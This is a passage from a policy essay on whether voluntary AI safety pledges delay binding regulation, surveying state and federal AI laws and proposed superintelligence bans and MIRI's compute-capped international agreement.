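The most direct evidence comes from experiments on environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, activists and government officials how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again.

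The voluntary measures varied in two ways. They could be deep (packaging with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all the companies in the industry or only half of them could take part. In a summary of the work, Malhotra (2019) reports the results of simulations based on the answers:

| Voluntary action | How often supporters of regulation prevailed |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies, shallow measures | 16% |
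| All companies, deep measures | 4% |

Whether the whole industry joined mattered more than how much the companies did. This should worry the groups, because the Seoul pledges had broad support among leading developers and let each company decide how strict to be. If these results carry over to AI, an industry can get most of the political benefit of a serious pledge from a broad one that requires little of its members.

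The experiment's results may not carry over to AI. Participants were reacting to hypothetical packaging policies, and it is easier to say you support a ban than to get a legislature to pass one. AI companies have also publicly weakened some of their pledges, which the experiment did not simulate.

Another pair of studies, in Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), found the opposite effect for practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. When companies announced they were adopting a practice, public support for a law requiring it could rise, though the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that people learn from the announcement that there is a problem to solve.

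The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing, while Malhotra and his colleagues asked about stricter ones. Perhaps pledges make it easier to turn existing practice into law and harder to go beyond it. That would help people who want published safety reports but hinder those who want a halt.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses an economic model of companies, activists and a regulator over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The savings may be worth the delay for rules on packaging, but not if the harm cannot be undone, as the four groups believe of superintelligence.

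### The case that pledges become law

Wildeford, writing during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, sees pledges as an early step toward law. One company writes an internal policy, governments persuade others to adopt something similar, the workable parts become standard practice, and legislators then require them. His model is aviation, where airlines agreed on safety practices through industry associations and federal regulators later built on them.

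He gives two further reasons to start with pledges. First, rules are hard to get right in advance, and bad ones last. The US law on environmental review, for example, can hold up clean-energy projects for four or five years. Second, pledges can have legal force before any new statute is passed, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent will often ask what similar companies do. A company that skips a safeguard most of its rivals have adopted is easier to sue.

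The aviation example supports Tegmark's argument less than it seems to. In 1926, when American passenger aviation had barely begun, Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and certify aircraft, at the industry's urging. Voluntary standards developed alongside these binding rules.

Wildeford doubts that the usual sequence is fast enough for AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, whereas AI can go from guessing at random on a task to superhuman performance in two or three years. Regulators also learn from accidents, and he points out that nobody would be left to write new rules after a catastrophe that killed everyone. He supports pledges as a first step, with governments ready to step in earlier than they normally would.

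Anthropic says this process has already started. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pause pledge, it said that safety frameworks like its own had informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. The laws' requirements clearly resemble those frameworks.

| Law | Main duties of frontier developers | Maximum fine | Can officials stop a model? |
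|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident and a new state office to oversee developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
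| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents; the code is one way to comply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes; the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The two state laws do what Wildeford predicted. In California, a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, which answers part of the complaint that nobody outside a company enforces its promises. But the company still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, and did not prevent the withdrawal.

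Europe has the stronger law, and it did not come from company pledges. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House pledges. Companies' frameworks helped fill in the details of a duty that legislators had decided on separately.

California and New York both considered barring the release of dangerous models. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar bar on release in June 2025, but the final version left it out. In both states, the provisions that became law were those closest to what companies had already promised.

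### Lobbying, and laws that governments promised

Lobbying may explain that result even if pledges had no effect. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later endorsed SB 53. The industry now funds both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund started in 2025, campaigns against strict state rules. It started with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president and others. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

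The tobacco companies did not split in this way, and the split among AI companies is evidence against treating them as one bloc that uses pledges to avoid law. Still, Anthropic has mostly supported rules close to its own practice, which are easier for it to follow than for a competitor with no safety framework.

Britain is evidence against the view that pledges lead to law. It co-hosted the Seoul summit and has a national testing institute, so it had more experience with pledges than almost any other country. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and its government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. The government has still not introduced the bill. It had other reasons to wait: among other things, it wanted AI investment and good relations with a US administration that dislikes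 regulation. But the pledges made waiting easier to defend, because ministers could point to companies already sharing models for testing.

In the United States, the first pledges did lead to a binding rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued three months after the White House pledges, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 after winning the election, so the pledges did not cause the rule's removal.

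### What Congress might pass

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). They differ greatly in how much they would bind developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September, would create voluntary national standards. Gottheimer's office says the aim is to let businesses and federal agencies see and stop dangerous AI agents on their own networks (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). That would help users of AI but would not affect developers' choices about training and release.

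The AI Kill Switch Act would go much further. It would require companies to be able to shut a model down completely, according to the office of Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, who supports the bill. It would generally cover systems that used more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

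In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

The same Senate draft would override state AI laws. Mollenkamp reported that the Great American AI Act, a 269-page House draft, would override state laws on AI development for three years. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) supports an override, arguing that one federal law would be better for consumers and companies than a costly and confusing patchwork of state rules.

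FLI and others disagree. In a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in September, they asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and said that companies' voluntary steps towards openness would "continue to fall short" without binding standards. They have some reason to worry, since Savell and her colleagues found six cases, all in North America, in which cigarette companies sought a higher-level law to override stricter local ones. Overriding state law does not reduce safety if the federal law is at least as strong, but Congress would be replacing a law with a pledge if it swapped SB 53 for voluntary standards.

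Civil society and labour groups, as well as industry, opposed the House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A bill can fail because some people think it too strict and others too weak, regardless of what companies have pledged.

The November elections could change the prospects for a binding law, because a new Congress takes office in January 2027. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing AI in October. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. When asked about stricter rules in July, he said the government was looking at controls, but he worried about falling behind China. He said of AI developers, "I don't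 want to restrict them from doing great work". A testing law is therefore much more likely than a ban on superintelligence like the one Senator Sanders has proposed.

### How to tell delay from preparation

If pledges prepare the way for law, companies should support bills in the new Congress that turn their promises into legal duties and give an outside body the power to enforce them. Companies that instead argue their pledges make such bills unnecessary will be using them as the cigarette companies used their code.

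The timing of changes to the pledges also matters. The cigarette companies dismantled their enforcement system soon after adopting the code. AI companies weakened their pause pledges after Washington turned against regulation, which looks similar, although Anthropic gave other reasons as well. If companies strengthen their pledges again as a federal law becomes more likely, and relax them if it fails, the threat of law was probably driving the pledges.

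A third sign is what the next laws require. So far, American laws have mostly made companies' existing practices compulsory. A law that let officials set the danger thresholds or stop a release would show that pledges can lead to requirements that go beyond what companies already do.

Two kinds of new evidence could do more than the existing evidence to settle whether pledges delay law. Researchers could repeat Malhotra's experiment with real AI pledges and ask separately about disclosure laws and bans. Lawsuits could also bring out AI companies' internal papers, as they did with tobacco, where the papers showed what cigarette companies privately expected their voluntary codes to achieve.

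## The bans and the treaty proposed in place of pledges

Even if pledges delay legislation, the laws the groups want might not work. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a ban has to stop some of today's work on ordinary AI systems before that work leads to one. Each proposal defines the banned work differently.

### ControlAI's bill in Britain

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as a first step toward an international agreement.

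ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from before the introduction, defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, get round or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. How clever the system is in other ways doesn't matter. That spares a brilliant medical system with no such power, but it leaves courts with something they cannot safely test. The draft therefore relies mostly on controlling three kinds of "precursor":

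- resources, above all computing power, whose main suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers;
- skills, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, when a system can do these things without real human direction;
- "accelerants", above all automated AI research.

The main offence would be intentionally doing work designed to develop a superintelligence or help bring one about. Doing such work with reckless disregard for the risk would also be an offence. Work designed to make a system materially better at a precursor skill would count as helping to bring one about.

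A separate section bans automated AI research, which the draft defines as enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has such autonomy if it influences the goals or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each major stage. A company could therefore let AI do nearly all the work as long as someone approved the goals and methods before each stage. Nominal approval might be enough, because the draft disregards nominal human involvement for hacking and the other skills but has no such rule for research.

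An individual could go to prison for life for the main offence or for automated research. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines if it continued the offence. The court would also have to confiscate the model and normally destroy it.

Under one clause, people charged with the intentional offence could not defend themselves by showing that they had followed "codes of practice, self-regulatory commitments" or similar arrangements that no law requires. Good intentions would not be a defence either. The clause does not cover recklessness, for which the court would have to consider any extra precautions a company had taken, as long as they were meant to prevent a superintelligence and not just to manage the risks of having one. A company could therefore cite its decision to stop training at a threshold in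 its own safety framework, but mostly could not rely on having added safeguards to an ever more powerful model.

### A coding model that gets better at hacking

Suppose a company in London trains a general model to write software and finds that the new version is much better at breaking into computer networks by itself. The company did not intend this, but it is likely, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

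Under the draft, the improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would see a meaningful increase in the model's ability. The court would then presume that the company's work carried a substantial risk of helping to bring about a superintelligence. To convict the company, prosecutors would also have to show that it failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would not have.

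The outcome would probably depend on regulations that do not exist yet. The home secretary would have to require developers to filter their training data, avoid rewarding hacking during training, and manage harmless abilities, such as coding, that tend to carry over into dangerous ones. If the company broke these rules and the breach was connected to the risk, the court could treat it as proof of recklessness unless evidence showed otherwise. If the company followed the rules, it would have a fair defence.

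A security firm would be in a worse position if it deliberately trained a model to break into its customers' networks, with their permission, to help them fix weaknesses. On a plain reading, this work is designed to improve a precursor skill, and good intentions are no defence. The firm's engineers could face life in prison for making a defensive tool. The draft has no exemption for supervised security work, though Parliament could add one.

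The offences also apply only to work that takes place at least partly in Britain. A company could escape them by moving its training, and the people who direct it, to another country.

### The bill's chances in Parliament

When Sobel introduced the bill, Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quoted its definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft's except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The article also describes the same main parts as the draft: new criminal offences, controls on precursors and a duty on the government to seek a global ban. The details are less certain. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for legislation they propose, and Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks Parliament's work, warns that bills at this early stage may have only a title and a summary.

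The second reading, when MPs first debate a bill as a whole, was due on 13 November, according to Stan. A private member's bill seldom gets further unless it is near the top of that day's list or nobody objects to it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. Sobel has written that he wants the government to make AI safety part of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

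The government refused to support the bill on the day it was introduced. It said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In May, an MP had asked ministers to move beyond voluntary commitments. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). By October, ministers had still not used the Act's powers to make AI safety regulations, according to a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, *AI safety*, 2026).

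MPs have the less drastic option of passing powers to inspect AI systems and halt dangerous work, which wouldn't require anyone to prove what a superintelligence is. *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI and of a legal right for officials to examine models. ControlAI's draft would fill both gaps by letting inspectors test a company's systems and letting the home secretary halt an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

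### The American bill and PauseAI's treaty

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face "the corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The office presents the bill as a way to make companies keep their pledges, and quotes those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pause.

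*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than ControlAI does. Its definition includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call that artificial general intelligence, a step below superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president said Astra might already qualify as general intelligence.

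Congress has milder proposals too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release, which is close to the licensing FLI has asked for. The act would not satisfy MIRI, which wants to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

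PauseAI's treaty would cover every UN member state, so companies could not move to a country without a ban. But one country with enough chips could undo the treaty by staying out, and PauseAI would need many more governments to agree at the start than MIRI would.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states could join. The two countries would form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections. The main limits concern computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip.

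| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training that uses more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Any training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would notice the last rule. An H100 can in theory do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. Assume that it manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful ones during training. Sixteen chips would then do 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second, and would need:

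- about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP;
- about six months to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP;
- about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would keep the same chips busy for about 50 years. The rule on clusters would therefore make it very slow to train a large new model in secret. It would do less to stop people from improving an existing model, because the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could pass the limit on further training in about six months. Developers use further training to make models better at reasoning and acting on their own.

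The cap on new training is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models.

A cap on computing power alone would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce a model that today requires 27 times as much computing power, more than GPT-4 used. MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating on the treaty harder to detect. It would exempt AI for specific uses, such as self-driving cars.

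Members of the coalition would keep AI chips and the machines that make them away from countries that did not join. If a country worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could use force as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and openness between states, then adding binding limits later. So MIRI's own route to a treaty also begins with voluntary steps, but by governments instead of companies. Those steps could help inspectors learn what to check, but until inspections are binding, a government could abandon its promise as easily as Anthropic abandoned its pause pledge.

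### Vague definitions and lost benefits

Critics such as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, object that the proposed bans are vague and would sacrifice the benefits of AI. The American bill is the most open to these objections. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would ban any system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models could already automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use.

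The bill reaches well beyond future superintelligence. Supporters of a ban might accept that, since the bill is also meant to pause advanced AI. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Congress would still have to distinguish AI that builds better AI from the help programmers already get from AI.

MIRI avoids most of the vagueness by using numbers. A company can tell whether a training run will pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it can only guess whether the resulting model could overthrow a government. But nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set the limit low because of it.

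They also concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI. They think this is worth it because even a 10% chance of extinction is far greater than any risk regulators accept in other industries. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would reach the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. A halt of decades would also forgo far more medical and scientific progress than a halt of two years.

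### Falling behind China

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has argued that restraint would hand the lead to China. MIRI largely agrees with him about a pause by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They propose binding both countries at once, and they admit that the United States would give up its lead. A joint agreement answers Sacks better than a national ban does, but it requires China's consent.

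Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

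This shows that both leaders will discuss control of AI, though it doesn't limit what either country may build. The two governments had already agreed in September to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. These are the kind of early steps MIRI has in mind. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be a much larger concession, and neither leader has publicly offered it.

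### Cheating and cheaper training

A government could sign the agreement and hide some of its chips. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month, and at 2025 prices they would cost only about $31 million. MIRI proposes that intelligence agencies look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Frontier training has so far taken many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so a large project would be hard to hide. A small one would be much easier to hide, and it would become more dangerous every year if training kept getting cheaper.

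The ban on research is meant to prevent that, but it would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues say that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so inspectors could interview many of them. But people can develop ideas without a warehouse or power line, and a single good idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress.

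AI that does research would make enforcement even harder. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before such systems existed, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Such systems may be close or may already exist. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research, according to Reason. If METR is right, limits on training alone are already less effective than when MIRI proposed them.

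A member could also leave the agreement and quickly start a large training run, because the agreement lets countries keep their chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give everyone else perhaps a decade of warning, but it would also end much of the AI use that MIRI wants to preserve.

### Concentrated power and the risk of war

Two governments would control the agreement at first, and they would have authority to track chips, monitor researchers and decide who may train a model. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give them unrivalled power, perhaps held by one to ten people. This is a strong reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for other readers, the agreement is certain to concentrate power immediately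 in order to prevent a concentration that may never happen.

The objection that enforcement could start a war is harder to answer. MIRI compares one superintelligence built outside the agreement with a mass nuclear exchange, and a government that accepted this comparison would have reason to bomb a data centre. The country under attack might retaliate because it thought the danger was exaggerated or suspected that its rivals wanted to destroy its industry. The draft includes a process for settling disputes before an attack, but this would help only if both sides trusted the evidence.

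MIRI modelled the preamble of its proposed agreement on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving. The treaty still probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but a similar record would not be good enough for MIRI's agreement, since by MIRI's own reasoning a single failure could kill everyone. The agreement might still give researchers more time, which would be valuable if they used it well.

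### How the halt would end

The proposals differ in how they would end. ControlAI's draft has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal it. The American pause would end once the new agency had its rules in place, but the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. MIRI would lift its restrictions when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly after decades. Its suggested conditions include a research field with years of success at making AI safe, broad agreement that the field's methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

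The second condition may be impossible to meet under the halt. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in very advanced systems, which the agreement would forbid anyone to build. Researchers could spend decades making today's models safe and still not know whether their methods would work on stronger ones. Governments would eventually have to accept that uncertainty or keep the ban permanently. The Executive Council would set overall policy, so the United States and China would make that choice unless the council had added members by then.
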